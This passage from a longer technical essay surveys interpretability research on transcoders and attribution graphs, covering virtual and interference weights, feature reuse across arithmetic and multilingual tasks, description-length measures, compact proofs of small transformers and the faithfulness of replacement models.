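A position's score alone doesn't fully explain the attention pattern either, because positions compete for attention. A head turns its scores into shares by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. With two positions, a score of 3 gets about 88 per cent of the attention if the other score is 1, but only 12 per cent if the other is 5. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", a person may also need to know what kept the scores of other words low. The information is available for every position, but people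 still have to search through it by hand.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the network, training it further to make its attention sparse. In the retrained GPT-2, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions accounted for 90 per cent of the attribution. In one example, five heads covered 80 per cent, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. A person therefore has far fewer attention steps to explain, but the chains they find belong to the retrained network, and the ordinary GPT-2 may work differently.

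## Do the same steps serve in other contexts?

A chain such as Dallas to Texas to Austin comes from the graph of one prompt. Even if every link passes its tests, the chain may be specific to that prompt, or several methods may fit the same answer. A step that does the same job on other prompts is more likely to belong to the network's general method.

Comparing a task with similar ones can change the explanation of how a model does it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) compared how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with how it answers similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums such as "6+8=". They found that the model adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 to February. Language models represent the months in a circle, so someone who studied only the month question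 might have concluded that the model moves six places round the circle.

Their evidence comes from copying parts of the hidden state between tasks. For each task, they found an 8- or 16-dimensional subspace that holds the answer at the last token. When they copied that subspace's contents from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers month questions on its own. Similar copying for weekdays and hours worked at least 40 per cent of the time.

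Copying in the other direction, from a question about months into an addition problem, made the model give the predicted number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. Totals of 3 and 15 both lead to March but produced different numbers after copying, so at that stage the model still holds the total and hasn't yet converted it to a month.

The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that MLP layer, do the addition in all four tasks. These are ordinary neurons, so a description in terms of neurons can also contain reusable steps. Reuse across tasks is therefore a reason to prefer features only if features make such steps easier to find or read.

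### Virtual weights

Transcoders offer a way to look for reusable steps in the weights themselves, without collecting prompts. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three routes by which one feature can influence another: directly through the residual stream, through attention heads, and through other features. Only the direct route has a strength that stays the same for every input. That strength is the virtual weight, the inner product of what the source feature writes and what the target feature reads. A cross-layer feature may write at several layers before the target reads, so its decoder vectors add up:

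$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,\ell}\Big)\cdot W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t}$$

Suppose, in two dimensions, the source writes $(0.5, 0.2)$ at layer 3 and $(0.3, -0.1)$ at layer 4, and a target at layer 5 has the encoder vector $(1, 0.5)$. The writes add up to $(0.8, 0.1)$, and the dot product of this sum with the encoder vector gives a virtual weight of 0.85. A text that activates the source at strength 4 adds 3.4 to the target's input, and one that activates it at strength 1 adds 0.85. The vectors don't change after training and the stream only adds, so the weight is 0.85 for every text, apart from rescaling by normalisation.

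In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues split one feature's contribution to another into a fixed weight and an activation that depends on the input. If an attention head carries the signal from an earlier position, the contribution also depends on how much attention the head gives that position, which changes with the input. A person therefore learns little from a large fixed weight through a head unless they also know when the head attends to that position.

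These weights belong to the transcoder and describe the network only as far as the transcoder copies it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes this point and cites a comparison less favourable to transcoders than the one by Dunefsky and colleagues. In the Gemma Scope release, transcoders did strictly worse than sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

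### Interference

Many virtual weights are never used. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the features those weights connected it to were not clearly related to games. They attribute this to interference. Because millions of features share the residual stream, nearly all of them are connected to some degree, and two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them.

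Superposition makes this unavoidable. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, return to the toy networks that store more features than they have dimensions, but treat them as circuits whose job is to pass each feature on to itself. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to every other feature. When five features form a pentagon, their directions are 72 or 144 degrees apart. For vectors of length 1, the weights between different features are then

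$$\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$$

The second is nearly as large as the weights the circuit needs but serves no purpose, so ignoring small weights is not enough. In a more complicated toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and useless weights overlapped in size.

Training a second toy network from a different random start helped separate the useful weights from the interference more cleanly, because the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks while the interference varied independently. Olah and colleagues present all this as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

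*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives the best demonstration in a trained language model. The model is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on a training prediction makes it worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly learned feature can't be the cause.

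The model still gets the word right because several routes contribute to the prediction. The route from the current token and its position favours "Mrs", the attention route favours "ely", and the MLP route favours "ATION". Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three.

Interference weights are real connections in the network, and some researchers suspect that they contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it. Someone who wants to know what a model does on ordinary text can probably ignore these weights, but there is less reason to ignore them if the worry is strange combinations of features. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference, but say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

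### Correcting for features that never meet

A cheap correction is to check how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use two versions. For a source $i$ and a target $j$ with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average direct contribution over a large body of text, counting only the places where the target is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to places where the target is strongly active, since weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning:

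$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Suppose a target feature is active on two of ten tokens, with strengths 1 and 3, and the source feature has strengths 2 and 4 on those two tokens. If the virtual weight between them is 0.2, ERA is $(2+4)/10 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ and TWERA is $(1\times2+3\times4)/(1+3)\times0.2 = 0.7$. Two features that are never active on the same token score zero on both measures, even if their virtual weight is 0.8.

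Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA put many more interpretable ones near the top. The interpretable connections that already had some of the largest raw weights, such as one to a feature for Ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top.

TWERA removes interference, but Ameisen and colleagues found that it also gives high scores to many extremely small virtual weights. If the source feature's activation averages 80 wherever the target feature is active, a weight of 0.01 scores 0.8. Two features that respond to the same texts can therefore look strongly connected although one hardly affects the other. The ranking also depends on the choice of text, so it loses part of the appeal of virtual weights, which are the same for every text.

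Inhibition is a worse problem. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so their score is close to zero. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This approach is sensible, but it requires someone to guess which contrast matters.

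Both scores also leave out attention. Turner and colleagues describe a feature that fires on line breaks in computer code, whose largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Attention carries an almost exactly opposite signal about position, so the two roughly cancel to a constant, but someone reading only the weights might think the feature tracks position. Attention to code-like tokens switches the feature on, and negative weights, which are among the most important, keep it from firing on other kinds of white space.

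Because the model was so small, Turner and colleagues could measure more directly what each weight does. They estimated how much removing each weight would change the model's predictions, and ranked the weights by the size of that change. The model's loss, measured in nats, was about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect raised it by only about 0.01. The weights with the most effect overwhelmingly improved its predictions.

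But writing out all the virtual weights had expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million, and nearly half the weights in a random sample helped on average. Even if many help only slightly, tens of millions would be left to interpret. Turner and colleagues think that a better score wouldn't help much and that the features may be the wrong units.

### Readable weights for two-digit sums

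Restricting the subject matter works better than correcting the weights for text in general. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of their 10,000 addition prompts. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, and most of the connections among them made sense. These connections follow the same pattern as the graph for 36+59 but cover the whole addition table.

The restriction to arithmetic removes most of the pairs of features that have no reason to be active together. People can also use the plots of each feature's activity over all the sums to check whether a connection makes sense given the two features it joins. Few other subjects allow this check, and Ameisen and colleagues found most connections outside arithmetic hard to understand. They had one success with features for harmful requests, which receive input from features for particular kinds of harm.

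### Addition in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the lookup feature for "_6 + _9" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active not only in prompts that look like sums but also in texts that don't mention addition. One was a table of astronomical observations that last 38 or 39 minutes, so an observation that starts at minute 6 should end at minute 45. Another was a table of costs that rise by a constant amount.

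The oddest case is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, 1995. The graph for this citation contains five features that also appear in simple sums, along with features related to the journal's age. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with the "_9 + _9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence because people had worked out the label from ordinary sums, and it was enough to predict the new last digit, since 9 and 9 make 18.

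Suppressing the lookup feature had only a weak direct effect on the answer. Most of the effect went through the features for the sum, as expected if the second step is also shared. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition remains unexplained.

The same step can also serve a different purpose. On "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9". Other features represent that the expression is unfinished, and they help make the 9 an input to the next step, which leads to 27. The role of a step therefore depends on other features in the context as well as on the fixed weight between two features.

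Lindsey and colleagues found these texts by looking at places where the feature was active, so we can't infer from the texts how often the model adds without it. For a test with rhyming couplets, they used a random sample of 25 poems instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku often activates features for a word that could end the second line before it starts writing that line. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" that they had found in other poems, the line ended with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time.

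### Opposites in three languages

Prompts in different languages are a demanding test, because they can have the same meaning without sharing any tokens. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the graphs they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

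The smaller number shows that a feature can be active in several contexts without doing the same work in each. But the swapping experiments suggest more sharing than the graphs do. The researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the model then gave a synonym in whichever language it was being prompted in. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in that language. The synonym swap took effect only at about four times the features' natural strength, but this threshold was similar in all three languages.

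At least one important link in these graphs, from the antonym features to the features for largeness, depends on changes in attention patterns. Virtual weights don't capture this kind of link, so here the swaps are better evidence of a shared mechanism than the weights are.

Lindsey and colleagues measured how common sharing is by recording which features were active on paragraphs about many topics and on their translations. They divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. If one version activates 100 features, the other activates 80 and they share 60, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. They used pairs of unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

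Features in the middle layers were much less tied to one language than those in the first and last layers. Overlap was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the 18-layer model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

The multilingual features for saying "large" still often have stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested whether the sharing arises because models are trained mostly on English text and use English as a common intermediate step. It compared models trained on different proportions of English and found shared representations and consistent circuits even in models with no dominant language, so the sharing doesn't seem to depend on English.

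### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

Other features are much less general than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. The features they did find were each active on only some of the prompts, and features tended to become less general as the transcoder grew.

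A small transcoder may have one feature for a concept where a large one has several, each covering a narrower range of contexts. Researchers call this feature splitting. A step might then recur throughout the network while the graphs show a different feature each time.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general feature on some inputs. The general feature may then respond, for example, to every U.S. city except New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty encourages this. A text about New York could activate both a "U.S. city" and a "New York" feature, or only a "New York" feature that writes both pieces of information. Suppose the two pieces lie in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. If the penalty depends on activation times decoder length, two features add $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty, while one feature adds $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx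 1.4$.

Absorption can make a general rule look false. If the "U.S. city" feature promotes an "American place" feature, a person would expect this to hold for every American city. It holds for Chicago, but the signal from New York takes another route with its own virtual weight, even if the original network processes the two cities the same way.

The result for "during" could mean that the transcoder has split one general step, or that the network reaches the word in several ways. Counting shared features can't distinguish between these explanations. Moving features from one prompt to another would be more informative, as it was for the antonyms, where features from English worked in French and Chinese.

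If people group related features by hand, as they do when reading graphs, all twelve prompts could contain a "say 'during'" group, though with different members each time. A claim that a step recurs would then depend partly on who did the grouping. Ameisen and colleagues admit that grouping by hand takes a lot of work, probably loses information, and makes generalisation across prompts harder to study. They would prefer transcoders that represent general and specific concepts side by side. Recent variants of sparse autoencoders attempt something similar.

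Splitting would matter less if the pieces followed a pattern. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes feature families, such as features for a given word in a given language, whose members have similar connections. The lookup features for addition are a good example, because someone who knows that "_6 + _9" promotes a 5 can guess what "_3 + _4" promotes without inspecting its weights. The features behind "during" have no comparably simple rule yet.

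Olah also hoped that features and circuits would recur across models, so that work on one would carry over to others. Most of his evidence came from image networks. Ameisen and colleagues found the same general structure for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 18-layer model. But each model has its own transcoder, so people have to match features by what they respond to and recompute the virtual weights for each model.

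## Is the new description shorter?

A feature that does the same job in many contexts also makes a description shorter, because a person has to define it only once. The minimum description length principle turns this into a measurement. It counts the bits needed for a dictionary, adds the bits needed to describe each case with that dictionary, and prefers the account with the lowest total:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{dictionary}) + \sum_i L(\text{case}_i \mid \text{dictionary})$$

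The two terms trade off against each other. If the dictionary has an entry for every possible case, each case has a short description, but the dictionary itself is enormous.

Bits are one way to measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish them from parsimony, which counts the entities in an explanation, and from complexity, the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Bits are the most practical of the three. Parsimony is hard to apply because people can disagree about what counts as one entity, and it counts a very complicated entity the same as a simple one. No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program.

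### Sending activations to a friend

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the principle to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The friend gets the decoder once, and then, for each token, a list of the active features and their strengths. With $L_0$ active features out of a dictionary of $D$, and $B$ bits for each strength, a token costs at most about

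$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. They work this out for one layer of GPT-2, with 7 bits per number.

| What the friend receives for each token | Numbers sent | Dictionary entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for each possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, which is 7 multiplied by $\log_2 D$, but their formula adds the two numbers. After correction, the sparse autoencoder still has the shortest code, though by a smaller margin. The comparison also favours it, because it captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing.

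These figures leave out the dictionary. The decoder holds 25,000 vectors of 768 numbers, or about 134 million bits at the same precision. Each token saves 3,971 bits compared with the raw activations, so the total saving exceeds the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. For a single ten-token prompt, the dictionary is over 3,000 times larger than the saving. The last code in the table can never save enough to offset its dictionary, which has more entries than anyone could write down.

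An even shorter message exists. A friend who already has GPT-2 needs only the text, at no more than 15.6 bits per token, and can recompute every activation exactly. But the friend then has the full trace and understands no more than before. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of the explanations of each one:

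$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

The description must let a person interpret each feature separately. Otherwise they would have to consider how features interact, and 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs. A decoder that adds up feature directions meets this requirement. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that sending the raw activations meets it too, but they describe those activations as too entangled to interpret, so the requirement can't be enough by itself to make a description interpretable.

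### Ten million features

The dictionaries behind attribution graphs are much larger. Ameisen and colleagues trained their biggest cross-layer transcoders on the 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Bits to name the active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | About 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | About 4,300 |

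The last column follows from the number of ways to choose the active features. For the 18-layer model it is

$$\log_2\binom{10{,}000{,}000}{88} \approx 1{,}600$$

Naming 88 features in order would take 88 × 23.25, or about 2,046 bits, but their order doesn't matter, which saves about 446 bits. Recording each feature's strength with 7 bits adds 616, for a total of about 2,200 bits per token. This covers every MLP layer of the model, so it is much shorter than a list of all the neuron activations.

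Naming a feature takes few bits even when the dictionary is huge. Doubling the dictionary to 20 million features would add only one bit per active feature, or 88 bits per token, but it would double the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary itself. Anyone who looks only at the number of active features will therefore always have a reason to enlarge the dictionary.

The dictionary can easily have more parameters than the network. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model, on a billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that transcoder has about 63 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the model. Most of them are in the decoder, since each feature has a separate vector for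 every layer it writes to. As a description of the weights, the rewriting is far longer than the original. It can be shorter only as a description of what happens on many inputs, and Ameisen and colleagues justify the computation needed for training in the same way, because one trained transcoder can be used for many graphs.

To match the original exactly, the new description must also include an error term for each layer, with as many entries as the MLP output it corrects. If the error's squared length is 11.5 per cent of the output's, the error vector is about a third as long as the output ($\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$). Each of its entries therefore needs only about 1.6 fewer bits than an entry of the output at the same precision. An exact description saves little, and most of the saving comes from accepting the error.

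People could also shorten the original description by ignoring weakly active neurons, which requires no dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with many cut-offs. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the best of the shortened neuron lists on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated ratings of interpretability. So the features do more than omit weak activity, although the comparison doesn't account for the size of their dictionary.

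### Sparse, but not too sparse

Researchers usually train for few active features, but this doesn't guarantee a short description. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of many sizes on images of handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error, and compared their description lengths. The features were point-like fragments when the dictionary was small and many features were active, and they looked like whole digits from the training set when the dictionary was large and few were active. Autoencoders between these extremes gave the shortest description, with features for strokes that several digits share.

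The same calculation can tell a useful case of feature splitting from a wasteful one. Suppose two properties, A and B, each occur on 10 per cent of tokens. A dictionary can have one feature for each. It can also split them into three features that are never active together, for A alone, B alone and both. If each feature's state is sent separately, a feature that is active with probability $p$ costs on average

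$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. With invented numbers for how often A and B coincide, the totals are:

| Tokens with both A and B | Bits, two features | Bits, three features | Average active, two features | Average active, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 8% | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The three-feature version always has fewer active features, so a sparsity penalty favours it in both rows. Description length favours it only in the second row, where the combination is common enough to justify its own entry. Some of the splitting that left Ameisen and colleagues without a general "say 'during'" feature may also have reduced the number of active features without shortening the description.

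Hierarchies can also shorten the description. If a "bird" feature can be active only when "animal" is, we need to specify whether "bird" is active only for tokens that concern animals. According to Ayonrinde and colleagues, this always takes fewer bits than separate features for "bird" and "other animal", but the saving can be tiny. If 10 per cent of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the hierarchy takes 0.569 bits per token and the separate features take 0.573.

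This method is for choosing among dictionaries researchers have already trained, and it has been fully tested only on the digits. The count also stops at the feature vectors, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that a person would still need to put the features into words.

### How many nodes a graph needs

The description that people actually read is a pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph, for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, at four thresholds:

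| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Suppose one node has 80 per cent of the influence and gets 90 per cent of its input from features, while another has 20 per cent of the influence and gets half its input from features. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. A pruned node's contribution counts as error, so if pruning removes a feature that supplied 20 per cent of the first node's input, the score falls to 0.66.

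Extra nodes add less and less to the completeness score. The first 27 nodes account for 0.58, the next 28 add 0.12, and going from 137 nodes to 236 adds only 0.04. These figures have no natural stopping point, and Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their default thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable. Because the score includes partial credit, 0.70 doesn't mean that the graph explains 70 per cent of the behaviour.

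Even 55 nodes are too many for most readers, so people sort them into named groups and publish a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes. Nobody counts the extra information this step requires. Recording which of eight groups each of 55 nodes belongs to takes only 165 bits, but the groups change from prompt to prompt, and no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried could produce all the groupings they needed. They also leave necessary but "boring" features out of the diagrams, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem, and deliberately don't score what remains, so the completeness of 0.70 applies only to the graph.

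Labels add hidden length too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the length of an explanation relative to background knowledge, and "say a capital" is a short label only because the reader already knows what a capital is. Labels are also usually too coarse. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their interpretations rarely capture exactly when a feature is active, so a reader who wanted to predict its activations would need a list of corrections, which is likely to be longer for shorter labels.

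### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Counting the steps of a proof avoids some of these problems, because a wrong label can't make a proof valid. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that have to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models have one attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends mostly to large numbers (each increase of 1 multiplies a number's share of attention by about 3.4) and copies whatever it attends to.

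Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights can never overstate a model's accuracy, plus a record of that calculation. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. Wherever their explanation of the model leaves something open, the proof has to assume the worst. They averaged the results over 151 trained models:

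| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one simplification | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first proof needs no understanding and must check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. The second relies on the fact that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the rest. That leaves at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations to consider, before allowing for repeated numbers.

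The simplification missing from the last proof shows how knowledge can replace calculation. Suppose researchers need the lowest value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, but trying every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$ would take too much computation. The crude method adds the lowest $f$ to the lowest $g$, even if these occur at different values of $y$. If researchers know that $g$ depends mainly on $y$, they can first add its average over $z$ to $f$, then assume the worst only about the small remainder. Knowing this about parts of the model doubled the guarantee without noticeably lengthening the proof.

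Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees overall, so the results don't show that understanding shortens a proof without weakening its guarantee. Proofs of the same length provide better evidence. Several of them assume that a number's size alone determines how much attention it gets, which is nearly true of these models. The truer it was of a model, the higher the accuracy the proof guaranteed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising approach because it favors many explanatory virtues at once.

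Small errors are the main obstacle to a short proof. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product of several weight matrices well, but when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up. If so, some true facts about a network have no compact proof, and this would matter more in a model with many layers. They also say that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models.

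### An MLP layer as an integral

The first compact proofs did not cover MLP layers, the part of a network that transcoders replace. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an MLP layer of 512 neurons in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent a number $a$ by $\cos(ka)$ and $\sin(ka)$ at a few frequencies $k$. Averaging the two inputs gives an angle of $k(a+b)/2$, which the MLP layer has to double. The earlier work had confirmed the doubling only by trying every input, so it described the features before and after the layer but not how the layer computes one from the other.

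Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has an angle $\phi_i$ on its input side and almost exactly twice that angle on its output side. The neurons for one frequency together approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. The rectangle's height depends on the inputs, and its width depends on the neuron's weights. One formula covers a group of neurons, leaving only their angles and weights to list.

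The explanation also makes it possible to bound the error with less computation. The relevant part of the curve has a slope of at most 2, so it stays close to the top of each rectangle, and a single pass through the neurons is enough to bound the error for all inputs. For the four frequencies in the main example, the bounds on relative error range from 0.48 to 0.70, while running every input shows that the true errors range from 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are loose because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this efficiently. Every neuron had matching input and output frequencies in 100 of the 151 models they trained.

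The integral predicts a weak signal for some pairs of inputs, but the model's logits better fit a formula without that weakness ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, smaller response in each neuron at double its main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer where the main signal is weak. Including this response makes the description longer than the integral alone, but it explains why these networks do better than the integral predicts.

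A transcoder would describe this layer as a list of features, each with its own threshold. The integral is probably shorter because it uses the regular spacing of the neurons' angles, and a list of separate features doesn't. So a preference for short descriptions doesn't necessarily favour sparse linear features, especially where a network arranges a property around a circle.

### Fifteen hundred athletes

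Some computations may have no short explanation. In *Fact Finding* (December 2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for about 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football.

Nanda and colleagues partly explained how a model recalls which sport a person plays. Early attention layers combine the parts of the person's name at its last token, and several early MLP layers then look up facts about the person. After that, a weighted sum of the residual stream is enough to recover the sport. But the researchers couldn't explain the lookup itself. They couldn't trace it to particular neurons or even to one layer, and they found no meaningful intermediate steps. Their best guess is that there is little more to find,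 and they advise treating these layers as a lookup table and studying how later layers use their output.

The fourth post in the series, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, considers what kinds of explanation are possible for pure memorisation. A rule for adding numbers that is learned from some sums applies to others, but knowing that Babe Ruth played baseball doesn't help predict Michael Jordan's sport. If the three sports were assigned to athletes at random in equal numbers, no description could be shorter on average than a table with $\log_2 3$ bits per athlete, or about 2,400 bits for all 1,500.

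Describing the intermediate steps wouldn't make the description shorter. Suppose the network sorts the names into two arbitrary halves in several different ways, then combines these sortings to find the sport. Since the names in each half have nothing in common, a person could describe a sorting only by listing which half each name is in, which takes about 1,500 bits. Two sortings would already take more space than the table of sports. A person can therefore have a short and complete account of what these layers do without a short account of how they do it.

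Real facts aren't entirely random, since a name can hint at a nationality and a nationality at a sport. Failing to find structure also doesn't prove there is none. A later review of the posts, on the same forum, called the results fairly negative and suggested trying other methods, such as transcoders.

Ameisen and colleagues traced the Michael Jordan prompt with a transcoder in their 18-layer model. One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features for saying a sport, and another runs from the name to features for basketball. A feature in the first layer already responds to the token pair "Michael Jordan". But the features active on his name also include some for other celebrities and some that respond to unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues note that the mechanisms there seem complex, as Nanda and colleagues had found.

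A feature for one famous name is in effect one row of the lookup table. It makes that row readable but doesn't shorten the table, and a dictionary that handles recall this way has to grow with the number of people the model stores facts about. Ameisen and colleagues say that even their largest dictionaries have too few features to cover every concept a model might represent, and that this is partly why their graphs contain error terms.

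## Does the description predict what the network does on new inputs?

A description can be short and still be wrong, so people need to check it on cases they didn't use to produce it. For a network rewritten in features, they can check whether the rewritten version gives the same outputs as the original on ordinary text, whether it still does so on text unlike its training data, and whether it responds as the original does when someone changes a feature partway through the computation.

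A description that predicts what the network does on ordinary text may still fail on unfamiliar text or under interventions, because different procedures can agree on every familiar input. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which work in many different ways but all return the same sorted list. Unfamiliar text and interventions are therefore better tests of mechanistic faithfulness.

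### Same outputs on ordinary text

The best replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for their 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The prompts were short passages taken at random from a public collection of text, limited to those where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. One ends "work in her lab over the", and the next word is "summer".

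In this test, the replacement model also computes its own attention patterns instead of using frozen ones. Its outputs matched the original network's more closely when the transcoders were larger, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones.

Match rates depend heavily on the model and the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match of 98.7 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from the tasks the paper studies. Even a rough copy of a model will find the right next token when a prompt leaves only one sensible choice, so the high rate alone doesn't show that the paper's transcoders are better.

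For images, "the same output" is a matter of degree. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLP layers of an image generator and left out the error terms. The new images kept the composition, object positions and style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the network's, in which case it would go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by making the transcoder match every layer's activations, but they can't rule it out.

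### A transcoder that memorises

Olah thinks researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain. If its features are interpretable and add up to the right activations, it may be awkward to use, but it won't mislead anyone about the contents. A transcoder describes a computation, so it can describe the wrong one even when its features are interpretable and its error is low.

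He shows this with a layer whose workings are known exactly. It returns the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For an input of −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the original neurons almost exactly.

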